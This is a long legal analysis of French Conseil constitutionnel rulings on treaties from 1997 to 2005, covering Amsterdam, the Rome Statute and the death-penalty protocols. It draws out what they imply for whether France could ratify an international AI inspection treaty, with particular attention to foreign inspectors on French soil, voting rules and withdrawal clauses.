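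In *Decision no. 97-394 DC of 31 December 1997*, the Conseil accepted the five years of unanimous voting but rejected both ways of moving to majority voting afterwards. The automatic change was easy to reject after the 1992 decision. The change by vote was harder to reject, because France could veto it. The Conseil objected that the vote would be a Community act, not a new treaty, so France would not have to ratify it and nobody could refer it to the Conseil under Article 54 or Article 61.

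Dumas told the members that the clause would have survived if it had made the change depend on each state's own constitutional requirements, as some other clauses of the treaty did. The French Parliament would then have had to approve the change, and the Conseil could have reviewed it. This is probably the decision's most practical lesson for an AI inspection treaty whose parties expect to strengthen it as the technology develops. Such a treaty can provide for later steps, but each step that removes a French veto should require approval under France's constitutional requirements.

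Pellet agreed with the result, because a vote that permanently removes France's veto amounts to a treaty in substance. He disliked the reasoning because the Conseil mentioned only the loss of its own review, although the change would also have bypassed Parliament and the President.

The Conseil also found that subsidiarity, the principle that the Community acts only where the states cannot achieve the aim well enough alone, might not be enough on its own to keep the transfers of power within acceptable limits. It did accept majority voting on the list of countries whose nationals need visas, because Amsterdam had copied that clause from the Maastricht treaty. The Conseil had already held the clause compatible with the amended Constitution in its second Maastricht decision, in September 1992.

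The members were less united than the text suggests. Guéna wanted to condemn codecision itself, arguing that democracy can work only within a nation and that the procedure gave the European Parliament powers belonging to the French one. Only Ameller supported him, and the proposal failed seven to two. Dumas objected that the Conseil had implicitly accepted codecision in 1992, when it applied to about a quarter of Community decisions in areas such as culture, health and the environment. Noëlle Lenoir thought the draft far too strict. She considered the new visa powers minor and said that, left to herself, she would not have found the treaty unconstitutional. She voted against several passages but for the decision as a whole, which passed eight to one.

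Dumas also raised a doubt about unanimity. A veto lets France stop a measure but not carry out a policy of its own, since every other state has a veto too. And a French minister can agree to something in the Council of ministers without asking Parliament. Dumas did not ask the others to adopt this doubt, because in 1992 the Conseil had treated unanimity as sufficient for visas.

### Auditors at the door

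One item in the 1997 minutes comes close to an AI inspection. The Amsterdam treaty stated expressly that the European Court of Auditors, which audits Community spending, could carry out checks on the premises of any person or company that received payments from the Community budget. International officials could therefore enter private offices in France and examine the books.

Dumas advised the members that this raised no constitutional problem, for several reasons. The power was very different from a power of search or seizure, since the person under inspection could refuse and the auditors could not force their way in. In practice, members of France's audit court accompanied the auditors. Anyone who received a subsidy had already agreed in writing to possible checks. And the Union had to respect fundamental rights, which should include the constitutional safeguards on searches.

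No member is recorded as having discussed the point. The decision does not mention it either, beyond the general statement that nothing else in the treaty was contrary to the Constitution. Pellet regretted this silence and read it as approval. The clause passed, but the reasons came from one member advising the others, and a later Conseil would not have to follow them.

They still suggest a way to design inspections. An AI developer could accept inspections in writing as a condition of something it wanted, such as a licence or public computing capacity. If it then refused entry, it would lose the benefit, but inspectors would not enter by force. But a developer that wanted to hide a training run might not apply for the benefit.

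### Which powers move, and who then decides

Dumas drew three criteria from the 1992 decision for the members to apply in 1997. The first is the field, and above all whether it is *régalien*, meaning one of the traditional core functions of the state, such as money, policing or justice. The second is how much of the power is transferred, since giving up a power is different from sharing it. The third is how the transferred power will be used, and here whether unanimity is kept or lost is decisive. He said these criteria combine "case by case".

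Pellet reduces the test to which powers France transfers and how decisions will be made afterwards. If the powers follow directly from the state's sovereignty, the transfer is presumed to conflict with the Constitution. The decision-making rules can rebut that presumption if they leave France enough control. This test explains the results on visas and asylum well, but it fits the single currency only if one adds Dumas's point that the permanent loss of an entire field is a conflict whatever the voting rule.

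Neither ruling settles whether a transfer of powers in a less sensitive field can conflict with the Constitution, and Pellet and Dumas disagree about it. Pellet thinks the Conseil could find a conflict if France lost all control over such a field. Dumas told the members that a transfer can affect national sovereignty only if the field does so by its nature, and that in 1992 the Conseil had paid no attention to large transfers in economic and trade policy, health, transport or research. Another member, Jacques Robert, objected that France was also giving up powers in health and scientific research, but he voted for the decision.

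An AI inspection treaty could fall on either side of this disagreement. If the Conseil saw it as regulation of research and industry, much of it would be acceptable under Dumas's view, including majority voting. If it covered military computing or gave inspectors police powers, it would affect the most sensitive areas of sovereignty, and France would probably need a veto over every important decision. The same data centre may serve both civilian and military customers, so the treaty's drafters could not count on the Conseil treating it as regulation of research and industry.

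### The objection that nobody has defined the test

Pellet's main complaint is that the "essential conditions" are defined nowhere. Article 3 gives the people national sovereignty without distinguishing its essential parts from the rest. In practice the Conseil declares a field sensitive without explaining why. In 1997 it simply stated that asylum, immigration and internal borders affect the exercise of national sovereignty. Pellet thinks its answer on currency rests on the old idea that coining money is a ruler's privilege, which was less obvious under the fixed exchange rates of the post-war decades. The three duties of the state from the 1985 decision might have become a definition, but the Conseil did not use them in 1992.

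The minutes support this complaint. Lenoir recalled that in 1992 Maurice Faure, who presented part of the case, had proposed finding that the clauses on a common foreign policy conflicted with the constitution. After lunch, she said, the members "miraculously" decided there was no problem. In 1997 the members debated whether certain matters affected national sovereignty "closely" or "directly", and finally deleted the adverb.

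The test could produce odd results. Pellet thinks the United Nations Charter would probably pass, because France has a veto in the Security Council. He thinks the founding articles of the International Monetary Fund almost certainly would not, although it is hard to imagine France staying outside it. If Pellet is right, an AI agency run like the Security Council, with France among the states holding a veto, would have a better chance of passing than one in which votes depended on financial contributions.

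When law-making powers move to the Community, French ministers vote in Brussels on matters that Parliament used to decide. The Conseil also leaves this shift out of account, although the text of Article 3 might suggest that it should count. Dumas said the Conseil ignored it deliberately, because it had meant to accept the Community as it stood, including its effects on Parliament. Pellet accepts that the opposite view would have required an amendment at every small step of European integration, but he calls the tolerance fragile, since a more scrupulous majority on the Conseil could end it.

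The vagueness does the most harm before signature, when negotiators could still change the text. The Conseil cannot fix an ambiguous clause afterwards by declaring it constitutional only if read in a certain way, as it sometimes does with French statutes. Dumas told the members that they could not do this with a treaty, because all parties must apply it in the same way.

The best reply to the objection builds on Vedel's point that those who can amend the Constitution have the final say. Dumas described a finding of conflict as the first phase of ratification, which tells the President and the Prime Minister which treaty clauses require a constitutional amendment. Alain Lancelot, another member, pointed out that half of the ten amendments to the 1958 Constitution had come in the previous five years. The people who can amend the Constitution are available to decide, so the Conseil does not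 need a perfect theory of sovereignty. It only needs to recognize when a question is important enough to put to them.

The reply holds only when the Conseil finds a conflict too readily, because the amending power can then correct the error. If the Conseil misses a conflict, the question never reaches the amending power, and the transfer needs only an ordinary statute. Guéna saw a different problem. A finding of conflict would lead to an amendment that gave away more sovereignty, but voting against that finding would let the treaty through as it was. Amending the constitution is also difficult. A government with a bare majority for ratification may not have the required three fifths of the Congress, the two houses sitting together, so a vague test can decide whether France joins.

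Some who disliked the repeated amendments wanted a single one that would cover later treaties. Faure, a strong supporter of European integration, said in 1997 that France should make its amendment broad enough to avoid having to return to the question each time. Pellet proposed a permanent clause consenting to transfers of powers needed for European integration, the organisation of international society and the preservation of peace, perhaps with a larger majority in Parliament required for each treaty. He also mentioned a smaller remedy for treaties outside the Community. France could respond to a finding of conflict with a reservation excluding the offending clause, provided that the reservation does not defeat the treaty's purpose. In an AI inspection treaty, that might work for a clause specifying which courts hear disputes, but hardly for the right of entry itself.

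## 1999: the International Criminal Court and foreign investigators on French soil

The Conseil's closest precedent for an AI inspection treaty is its 1999 decision on the International Criminal Court ("the Court"). At a conference in Rome on 17 July 1998, 120 states voted for the Rome Statute, a treaty to create a permanent court that would try individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Seven states voted against it, including the United States and China. France signed the next day. On 24 December, President Chirac and Prime Minister Jospin referred the treaty to the Conseil under Article 54. On 22 January 1999, in decision 98-408 DC, the Conseil ruled that France had to amend the Constitution before ratifying the treaty.

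Many constitutional lawyers had expected this result, but for only one of the reasons the Conseil gave. The Rome Statute grants no immunity to heads of state, ministers or members of parliament, while the French Constitution does. The Conseil d'État had pointed out this conflict in the draft treaty in February 1996, and one lawyer wrote in the *Gazette du Palais* that a referral was unnecessary because the answer was already known. *Rapport sur le projet de loi constitutionnelle* (Vidalies, 1999), a report to the Assemblée nationale on the amendment that followed, notes that this view was only partly right. The Conseil also found two conflicts with the essential conditions, one of which concerned a modest power to investigate in France without French officials present.

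### Three grounds, and no need for reciprocity

Paragraph 13 lists three grounds on which a treaty can fail: it contains a clause contrary to the Constitution, calls constitutional rights and freedoms into question, or infringes the essential conditions for exercising national sovereignty. In 1992 and 1997 the Conseil had named only the first and third. Vidalies thinks it added rights and freedoms to suit a treaty about criminal trials. The Conseil's own English translation, *98-408 DC* (1999), omits the essential conditions from this paragraph, so readers need the French text to follow the rest of the decision.

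In 1992 and 1997 the Conseil had accepted transfers of powers only "subject to reciprocity", but in 1999 it also dropped this condition. It reasoned that the 1946 Preamble allows France to conclude treaties that promote peace and security and secure respect for the general principles of international law. Such a treaty may create a permanent court that protects the fundamental rights of every human being by punishing the gravest attacks on them. The Conseil concluded that, because of this purpose, each state must perform its obligations whether or not the others perform theirs, so the reciprocity condition in Article 55 does not apply.

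Under a trade treaty, France lowers a tariff because its partner lowers one too, and if the partner stops, France loses what it bargained for. The duty to bring the perpetrators of genocide to trial does not depend on such an exchange, so another state's failure to arrest a suspect gives France no reason to let its own suspect go.

The Conseil could have reached its result without the exemption. For European treaties, it had looked for reciprocity only in how they take effect. The same approach would have worked here because the Rome Statute also has a procedure for states that do not cooperate, which can lead to a referral to the UN Security Council. Vidalies concludes that the Conseil expressly ruled out reciprocity so that France could not later use Article 55 to escape its obligations. Pellet, in *A French Constitutional Perspective on Treaty Implementation*, thinks the Conseil was right.

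The Conseil would probably look for reciprocity in an AI inspection treaty. Limits on AI training are closer to arms control, where each state accepts limits because its rivals do. Supporters of the treaty might claim the same exemption on the ground that dangerous AI threatens everyone, but that argument is weak because the exemption depends on the kind of obligation involved, not on how many people benefit. The French government might prefer reciprocity anyway, since it would keep a constitutional argument for turning inspectors away if another party had shut them out.

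### Immunity and fair trials

Article 27 of the Rome Statute applies the treaty to everyone, whatever their official position, and immunities under national law do not prevent the Court from trying a person. Under the French Constitution as it stood in 1999, the President had immunity for official acts, except in cases of high treason, and while in office could face criminal charges only before a special High Court of Justice. Only another special court could try ministers for crimes committed in the exercise of their duties. Members of Parliament had immunity for their votes and opinions, and in most cases arresting them required permission from the governing body of their house.

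The Conseil compared these articles with Article 27 and found a conflict. As with the municipal vote in 1992, a contradiction with the text of the Constitution was enough, and the Conseil did not consider how much the immunities mattered or how likely a French President was to be charged with genocide.

The Genocide Convention of 1948 also provides for punishing rulers, and its similar conflict with the French Constitution had gone unnoticed for decades, or at least had no consequence. Rudolf (2000), in *Statute of the International Criminal Court*, notes that when France ratified the convention in 1950, the Constitution of the time gave the President and ministers almost the same immunities as the 1958 Constitution. The Conseil did not exist yet, so nobody could refer the convention to it.

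An AI inspection treaty would raise this problem only if it made office-holders personally answerable, for example by letting an international court try a minister who had helped to hide a training run.

The Conseil found no conflict on rights and freedoms. It found that the Rome Statute presumes the accused innocent, defines crimes precisely enough to prevent arbitrary convictions, and does not punish acts committed before it took effect. It also found that the Statute provides for independent judges, protection of the rights of the defence, reasoned judgments and a right of appeal. The Conseil held that no constitutional rule requires a time limit on prosecuting the gravest crimes, although the Conseil d'État had advised in 1996 that such a limit was needed for all crimes except those that by nature have none. Warnings from the Conseil d'État are usually a fair sign of trouble, but they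 can be too strict.

If an AI inspection treaty allowed an agency to punish developers, the Conseil would probably go through a similar list. A ban on training runs above a stated amount of computing power would be much easier to defend as precise than a ban on "dangerous" training.

### When the Court can take over from French judges

The sovereignty question was mostly about who makes the final decision on a prosecution. The Rome Statute makes the Court "complementary" to national courts. It must decline a case if a competent state is investigating or prosecuting it, has investigated and decided not to prosecute, or has already tried the person. Before proceeding, the prosecutor must notify the state, which according to Vidalies then has a month to say that it is dealing with the matter. The UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, by contrast, could take cases away from national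 courts. Vidalies describes the Rome Statute's arrangement as a sharing of powers more than a transfer of them, yet the Conseil still tested it against the essential conditions. A treaty can therefore fail that test even if it does not completely transfer any French power.

The Court may nevertheless take a case when a state is unwilling to prosecute genuinely. The Rome Statute lists three kinds of evidence for this: the state began proceedings to shield the person, delayed them without justification, or conducted them without independence or impartiality. The delay or the lack of independence or impartiality must also be inconsistent with an intention to bring the person to justice. On similar grounds, the Court can retry someone whom a national court tried only for show.

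This clause allows an international body to declare that the French justice system is acting in bad faith, and to override it. The Conseil accepted it for two reasons. First, a treaty in force binds the parties and must be performed in good faith (*pacta sunt servanda*). If France deliberately evaded its obligations, the Court's intervention would follow from a promise France had already made. Second, the treaty lists the situations in which the Court may intervene "exhaustively and objectively" (*limitativement et objectivement*), so the Court cannot add others.

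The word "objectively" is too strong, because whether a delay is unjustified, or whether a French prosecutor meant to protect someone, is a matter of judgment for the Court's own judges. The Conseil seems to have meant that the treaty names facts someone has to prove, rather than letting the Court step in whenever it disagrees with the outcome.

The Court may also act when a state cannot carry out the proceedings because its judicial system has collapsed or is unavailable. The Conseil accepted this too, without giving a reason. Vidalies bases one on Article 16 of the 1789 Declaration, under which a society that does not guarantee rights has no constitution. If French courts no longer functioned, France would have little sovereignty left for the Court to infringe.

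Under the Rome Statute, crimes within the Court's jurisdiction have no time limit for prosecution, and a national amnesty does not stop the Court. France might therefore have to arrest and surrender someone whom French law no longer allowed anyone to prosecute, even though its courts were working and nobody was trying to shield the person. The Conseil held that this would infringe the essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty. It had just accepted that the gravest crimes may be exempt from time limits, but it objected that the Court could set aside a choice Parliament had made in good faith.

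Vidalies reasonably thought the danger from amnesties very hypothetical, because French amnesty laws generally exclude the gravest crimes. Time limits were a more practical concern. French law then set time limits on prosecuting all crimes except crimes against humanity, so France could lose the right to prosecute a war crime while the Court kept it.

By analogy, a clause allowing an AI agency to take over when France shields a developer has a good chance of passing review if it lists the signs of shielding, such as refusing a visit, delaying it without justification, or sending officials who report to the ministry that funds the company. A clause allowing the agency to reopen any inspection whose result it disliked would look more like the amnesty problem, especially if France had settled the question in good faith under its own law. The analogy is imperfect because an amnesty is an act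 of Parliament and an inspection report is not.

### Who may investigate in France

In paragraphs 36, 37 and 38, the Conseil then examined three sets of clauses on the prosecutor's investigations in France. It accepted the first two sets.

In paragraph 36, the Conseil considered the normal procedure, in which the Court asks a state for help and the state's own authorities identify and question people, gather evidence, and carry out searches and seizures under national law. If a fundamental legal principle of general application in that state forbids a measure, the state must consult the Court but need not provide the measure in the form requested. The state can refuse all or part of a request for documents or evidence that affect its national security, and in some circumstances it can postpone its response. The Conseil held that these rules, taken together, guarantee respect for the essential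 conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty. This did not surprise Vidalies, since some critics thought the rules protected states too much.

Paragraph 37 of the decision concerns Article 57 of the Rome Statute, which allows a chamber of the Court's judges to authorise the prosecutor to take certain investigative steps in a state without first securing its cooperation. The judges can do so only if no competent part of the national judicial system is available to act on a request. The Conseil found no infringement, for much the same reason as in the case of a collapse of the courts.

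Article 99(4) allows the prosecutor to carry out certain acts on a state's territory without that state's authorities present, even when those authorities are working normally. The prosecutor may, for example, take statements from witnesses or inspect "a public site or other public place". The Conseil acknowledged that these acts involve no coercion, but held in paragraph 38 that, "in the absence of particular circumstances", a power to carry them out without the competent French judicial authorities present was liable to infringe the essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty.

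The outcome depended on whether French authorities, if any were available, took part, and not on the force involved or the privacy of the place. The Conseil accepted the coercive searches and seizures in paragraph 36 but not the voluntary interviews in paragraph 38. Similarly, an investigator may inspect a private office through a French search but may not officially inspect a public square alone.

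Vidalies traces this rule to 1980, when the Conseil reviewed the Franco-German convention on mutual assistance in criminal cases. The Conseil held that, because of national sovereignty, only French judicial authorities may carry out acts in France that a foreign authority requests in a criminal case, and they must do so in the forms that French law lays down. The convention respected that rule, so the Conseil upheld it. Vidalies also cites the European Court of Auditors, whose visits to French companies the Conseil accepted in 1997. He says the Conseil accepted them because French auditors always went along, but that was only one of several reasons that Dumas gave the other members.

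### Was paragraph 38 too strict?

Critics can point out that Article 99(4) is narrower than the Conseil's summary of it. The prosecutor must consult the state before acting directly, and may conduct interviews without the state's authorities present only where this is essential for carrying out the request. A witness to crimes by soldiers or police, for instance, may not dare to speak in front of an official of the same state. The Conseil did not discuss consultation or the witness's position when it assessed this article, although it had counted consultation in the treaty's favour two paragraphs earlier.

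Pellet, summarising the case law, concludes that a treaty jeopardises the essential conditions if it allows majority voting on important matters, lets outside authorities investigate in France, or gives foreigners a vote in national elections. It does not if French authorities keep the power to decide, or if only they can act on French territory, even when they must act in a particular way. Powers granted to others are also acceptable if they are minor, temporary or justified by urgency. Voluntary interviews and visits to public places by the Court's investigators seem minor, yet in 1999 the Conseil found that they jeopardised the essential conditions. Judging by that decision, the bar on outside investigators outweighs the exception for minor powers.

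A defender of the decision can answer that the acts are minor but the prosecutor's official capacity is not. Anyone may talk to people in a public square, but the prosecutor does so to build a criminal case, and the statement may help to convict someone. A state can reasonably want its own magistrates present when foreign officials take evidence on its soil, and sending one takes little effort. This is a good argument for a general rule, but it is less convincing for the frightened witness. The phrase "in the absence of particular circumstances" may have been meant to leave room for such cases.

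Nobody has explained the phrase, and the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire de la décision n° 98-408 DC du 22 janvier 1999*, published in its own journal, repeats it without an example. Urgency is the most likely meaning, because in 1991 the Conseil had accepted that foreign police could pursue a suspect into France when there was no time to alert the French police.

Pellet calls the essential conditions test a commendable attempt to reconcile the French Constitution with international cooperation. He likens it to a standard of reasonableness, which allows the Conseil to adapt to the case in front of it. But he finds the test too vague for negotiators to predict its outcome, and his own forecasts illustrate the problem. In 1998 he thought the United Nations Charter would probably pass. In this later commentary he lists the Charter among the treaties that would most probably have failed,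 together with the European Convention on Human Rights and the treaties founding the European Communities.

He still regrets the repeated amendments. France added Article 53-2 to the Constitution so that it could recognise the Court's jurisdiction under the Rome Statute.

### From a prosecutor to an AI inspector

Whether paragraph 38 would apply to AI inspections depends first on how narrowly the word "judicial" is read. The Conseil wrote about French judicial authorities in a case about criminal investigations, and the 1980 rule concerned assistance in criminal matters. AI inspectors would check whether a company kept to agreed limits, which is closer to a tax audit or a factory inspection than to a criminal investigation. On a narrow reading, the rule protects only the French monopoly on criminal justice and does not cover administrative inspections.

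On a broad reading, the 1999 decision covers any official inquiry that foreign officials conduct in France. Pellet reads the case law broadly, writing of outside authorities who "investigate" without limiting this to crime. The decision's wording supports the narrow reading, which covers only criminal investigations, but a government that relied on that reading would be taking a risk. If the agency could pass its findings to prosecutors, or if breaking the treaty's limits were a crime, an inspection would hardly differ from a criminal investigation.

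If the broad reading is right, some activities that look harmless would raise constitutional problems. An inspector who met a willing engineer in a Paris café to ask about an undeclared training run would be doing almost exactly what the Conseil objected to. Reading a French data centre's logs from an office abroad is harder to classify, because paragraph 38 concerns acts on the territory of the state and the decision does not deal with remote collection of evidence.

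It is also unclear what the French officials must do. In paragraph 38 the Conseil objected to acts carried out without French authorities *present*, which suggests that a French magistrate or official who accompanies the inspectors would be enough. Under the rule of 1980, French authorities must carry out the acts themselves. An AI inspection treaty could easily satisfy paragraph 38 but not the 1980 rule, for example if international experts examined the chips and records while a French official looked on.

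The minutes of the sitting might show which version the members had in mind. Eight members sat, including Pierre Mazeaud, who in 1991 had led the deputies' challenge to Schengen and its provisions for foreign police. An organic law of 15 July 2008 opens the Conseil's archives after 25 years, according to the summary of Mathieu, in *Les grandes délibérations du Conseil constitutionnel 1958-1986*. The minutes have therefore been open since January 2024, but they do not appear to be online. *Compte rendu de la séance du mardi 15 juin 1999* (1999), the minutes of a sitting five months later on the regional languages Charter, is online, and it is frank. In it Georges Abadie, who had also sat in January, begins by telling his colleagues that the spirit of the Charter wounds him.

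France's arrangements with the Court follow the stricter version. In 2002 Parliament considered a bill by the senator Robert Badinter on cooperation with the Court. *Rapport sur la proposition de loi relative à la coopération avec la Cour pénale internationale* (Vidalies, 2002) presents the bill as a set of procedural rules that France needed before the Court opened. Under the resulting Article 627-2 of the code of criminal procedure, a Paris prosecutor or investigating judge executes the Court's requests, and the Court's prosecutor or a representative may attend. An AI inspection treaty could likewise have French officials conduct the inspection, with international inspectors present to say what they wanted to see. The weakness is that the inspectors would depend on the skill and goodwill of the French officials.

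A body with both French and international members is another way to involve French authorities. In May 1998 the Conseil reviewed a French statute that gave representatives of the UN High Commissioner for Refugees a third of the seats on each panel of the commission that hears asylum appeals. According to Pellet, the Conseil started from the principle that France may not entrust functions inseparable from national sovereignty to foreigners or to representatives of international organisations. It then allowed an exception, as far as necessary to carry out an international agreement, if the essential conditions remain intact. It found that they did because the UN representatives were in a minority. Pellet calls the reasoning tortuous, but the decision would support a French inspectorate in which international experts held a third of the seats as full members, not observers.

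The Conseil did not specifically object to several features of the Rome Statute that an AI agency might copy. The states parties adopt the Court's rules of procedure and evidence by a two-thirds majority. An amendment to the Statute can enter into force once seven eighths of the parties have ratified it, so France could in principle face an amendment it had not accepted. Changes to the list of crimes are an exception and apply only to states that ratify them. The lack of objection to the amendment clause is hard to reconcile with the Amsterdam decision, in which the Conseil rejected changes to voting rules that France would not have to ratify. The Conseil mentioned the vote on the rules of procedure only when it described the treaty, and it did not discuss the amendment clause. It declared at the end that no other provision was contrary to the Constitution. That finding has legal force, but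 negotiators can learn little from it about how the Conseil would treat a similar clause if someone challenged it.

Any state can leave the Rome Statute on a year's notice, but the Conseil still found some of its clauses contrary to the Constitution. It did not mention the right to leave, although in 1985 it had counted such a right in favour of the protocol on the death penalty. A withdrawal clause in an AI inspection treaty would still be worth having, but it would not make it constitutional for inspectors to act alone.

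The hardest case is a French refusal to cooperate. Suppose an AI inspection treaty requires a French official to be present at each visit, and France never sends one because it wants to protect a national champion. The drafters might add a clause letting inspectors go in alone when this happens. The Conseil's reasoning on bad faith would support the clause, since France would be breaking its promise and the treaty would define the breach in advance. But that reasoning was about which court may try a case, not about who may enter a building. The Conseil was stricter on investigations, and objected even to voluntary interviews held without French authorities when those authorities were available. The Rome Statute does not let the prosecutor use coercion without the state's cooperation if the state is able but unwilling to help, so the Conseil never had to decide whether bad faith could justify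 that. The exception in paragraph 37 covers only authorities that are unavailable, and officials who stay away on their minister's orders probably would not count.

The government could argue that a deliberate refusal is one of the "particular circumstances" that paragraph 38 leaves open, but it would be unwise to ratify on that basis without asking the Conseil. A safer clause would keep inspectors out after a refusal and impose other consequences. For instance, the agency could report the refusal to the other parties, which could stop selling France advanced chips until the visit took place.

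## 2004 to 2012: the European Constitution, Lisbon and the fiscal treaty

In 1997 Roland Dumas advised the Conseil to assess transfers of powers case by case, weighing the field, the extent of the transfer and the voting rule. In four decisions between 2004 and 2012, the Conseil turned that advice into fairly firm rules. Two concern treaties that reorganised the European Union. The other two concern the death penalty and national budgets. These are in some ways more useful for an AI inspection treaty, because they deal with treaties other than the EU's founding texts.

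### A treaty called a constitution

On 29 October 2004 the EU's member states signed the Treaty establishing a Constitution for Europe ("the European Constitution"), which would have replaced the earlier European treaties with a single text. President Chirac referred it to the Conseil the same day. The Conseil's president was now Pierre Mazeaud, who as a deputy had led the challenge to Schengen. Three weeks later, the Conseil constitutionnel ruled in *Traité établissant une Constitution pour l'Europe* (2004), decision 2004-505 DC, that France had to amend its Constitution before ratifying the treaty, though not because the treaty was called a constitution.

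Article I-6 of the treaty gave EU law primacy over the law of the member states. The Conseil accepted this without requiring a constitutional amendment. It reasoned that the text was still a treaty, because it had the usual rules on entry into force, revision and withdrawal, so its title did not affect the French Constitution's place at the top of French law. The treaty also obliged the Union to respect its members' national identity, including their constitutional structures, and the signatories had declared in an annex that Article I-6 gave primacy no wider scope than before. France had already accepted that scope in Article 88-1, added to its Constitution in 1992, which says that France takes part in a Union of states that have chosen to exercise some of their powers in common. The Conseil reads that article as recognising a European legal order that is part of French law and distinct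 from international law.

*Deux ou trois pas dans les nuages*, an editorial in the journal *Droits fondamentaux*, calls this a rather formal syllogism, in which the French people, acting under a supreme French Constitution, authorise a treaty that itself gives primacy to European law. The criticism is fair. If EU law owes its force in France to the French Constitution, it is hard to see how it could override that Constitution, yet the EU's court has long held that it does. The Conseil avoided the contradiction by finding that nothing had changed. It returned to the problem in 2006, ruling that EU law may not override principles inherent in France's constitutional identity unless those who can amend the Constitution consent.

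An AI inspection treaty concluded outside the EU would not raise this difficulty, because Article 88-1 would not cover it.

When the Conseil reviewed the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which formed the second part of the European Constitution, it relied on the drafters' official explanations, which the treaty required courts to take into account. Some of the Charter's articles looked hard to reconcile with French law. One protects the right to show one's religion in public, while Article 1 of the French Constitution makes the Republic secular. According to the explanations, this article means the same as its counterpart in the European Convention on Human Rights, and the Strasbourg court that applies the Convention had accepted French-style secularism. The Conseil therefore found no conflict.

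The Conseil took the same approach to the ban on trying someone twice. The explanations confined the ban to criminal law, and the text barred a second trial for the same offence, not for the same facts. French courts could therefore still punish attacks on the nation's fundamental interests.

The Conseil cannot resolve an ambiguous treaty clause by choosing a reading compatible with the French Constitution, but the parties can agree on such a reading in advance and record it in an explanatory note. Negotiators of an AI inspection treaty could attach one stating, for instance, that "access" never includes entry by force. Courts would probably give the note weight only if the treaty itself required them to use it, as the European Constitution did.

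### Powers "inherent in the exercise of national sovereignty"

The European Constitution conflicted with the French one because of the powers it gave the EU. Until 2004, the Conseil had asked whether a transfer of powers affected the essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty. That year, it also described the most important powers as those "inherent in the exercise of national sovereignty" (*inhérentes à l'exercice de la souveraineté nationale*).

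The phrase does not define which fields it covers. In 2004 the Conseil applied it to border checks, cooperation between courts in civil and criminal cases, police cooperation, foreign policy and, less obviously, rules on the use of the euro. It gave no reason for any of these choices. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire, Décision n° 2012-653 DC du 9 août 2012* (2012), which looks back over these cases, calls such matters *régalien*, the word Dumas had used. Pellet's 1998 complaint that the Conseil declares a field sensitive without explaining why still holds.

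The phrase largely settles the disagreement between Pellet and Dumas about less sensitive fields. The European Constitution made majority law-making the normal procedure for almost everything the EU does, and the Conseil objected only in the fields it considered sovereign. In practice, Dumas's view that only sovereign fields count has prevailed.

An AI inspection treaty could contain both kinds of power, such as a limit on the computing power used in training and a right to enter buildings and copy records. The Conseil reviews treaties clause by clause, so it might accept majority voting for the limit and reject it for the inspections.

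### 2005: France must be able to leave

In 1985 the Conseil counted an exit clause in a treaty's favour, and in 1991 it did not object to a treaty that lacked one. It did not state a rule on exit clauses until 2005.

On 22 September 2005 President Chirac referred two treaties against the death penalty to the Conseil. Protocol 13 to the European Convention on Human Rights, signed in 2002, abolishes the death penalty in all circumstances, including wartime. A 1989 protocol to the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights ("the UN protocol") lets a state reserve, when it ratifies, the right to execute people in wartime for extremely serious military crimes, if its law already provides for this. The Conseil approved the stricter Protocol 13 but found that the UN protocol infringed the essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty.

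In decision 2005-524/525 DC of 13 October 2005, the Conseil held that France infringes the essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty if it adheres irrevocably to a commitment that touches a field inherent in that sovereignty (paragraph 5, reprinted in Badinter 2007, *Projet de loi constitutionnelle relatif à l'interdiction de la peine de mort*, a report to the Sénat). The Conseil was reviewing two protocols that ban the death penalty. It found Protocol 13 to the European Convention on Human Rights compatible with the Constitution because France could denounce it under the Convention's exit clause. It found the UN protocol incompatible because France could not denounce it and would have been bound even if "an exceptional danger" threatened the existence of the nation.

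Neither the UN protocol nor the Covenant to which it belongs mentions withdrawal. Houillon (2007), in *Projet de loi constitutionnelle relatif à l'interdiction de la peine de mort*, the parallel report to the Assemblée nationale, explains how the Conseil handled this. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave a treaty without an exit clause only if the parties meant to allow it or if the nature of the treaty implies it. France has not ratified the Vienna Convention, but the rule is also international custom, which the 1946 Preamble requires France to respect.

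The UN Human Rights Committee, which supervises the Covenant, had concluded in 1997 that neither exception applied. Another protocol to the Covenant, adopted on the same day, has an exit clause, so the Committee reasoned that the drafters must have left it out of the other texts on purpose. The Committee also thought that a treaty codifying universal human rights is not temporary by nature. North Korea had tried to leave the Covenant that year, but the UN Secretary-General replied that it needed the consent of all the other parties, and by 2000 it was again submitting to the Committee's supervision. Some lawyers disagreed with the Committee about the protocol before the Conseil, because states can denounce very similar European and American protocols, but the Conseil did not follow them.

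Houillon argues that the right to leave mattered more than what the treaty required because a sovereign power is one that can undo what it has done. Abolishing the death penalty leaves that power intact because Parliament can change its mind, but a promise never to restore the penalty, whatever happens to the country, reduces it. Houillon quotes a note on the decision in which Jean-Éric Schoettl also says that complete abolition has no effect on sovereignty in normal times, but an irrevocable commitment does.

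Houillon doubted that the option to leave Protocol 13 was much use. Leaving requires six months' notice, while a President using emergency powers under Article 16 might have to act within days. Lawyers had already disputed in 1985 whether a state could leave a protocol without also leaving the Convention. If it could not, leaving Protocol 13 would also mean leaving the Council of Europe, the organisation behind both. And if every European state ratified the protocol, abolition could become international custom that would bind France even after it left.

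These objections are strong if the aim is to let France respond to an emergency, but weaker if it is to keep the final decision in French hands. The Conseil seems to have had both aims in mind, since it mentioned a threat to the nation's existence when it rejected the UN protocol, but did not ask whether six months would be quick enough when it approved Protocol 13. Its check is formal, which at least makes it one of the few parts of the test whose result negotiators can predict.

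The 2005 rule makes the 1991 decision on Schengen a poor precedent for leaving out an exit clause. In 1991 the Conseil relied partly on the parties' ability to change the convention by common agreement. Houillon argues that an exit requiring the consent of all the other parties is not enough, because sovereignty means being able to leave unilaterally. Schengen also concerned border checks, which the Conseil placed among the sovereign fields in 2004.

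Drafters of an AI inspection treaty might prefer no exit clause, because a state that planned to break the limits could otherwise leave first. If the Conseil considered inspections a sovereign matter, a treaty that France could not leave would need a constitutional amendment for that reason alone. If the treaty did not mention withdrawal, the outcome would be uncertain, because the Conseil would have to decide whether the parties' intentions or the nature of the treaty allowed France to leave. A treaty can still make leaving slow. Under the clause that the Conseil accepted in 2005, a state must wait five years after joining and then give six months' notice. It is not known how much longer a delay the Conseil would accept.

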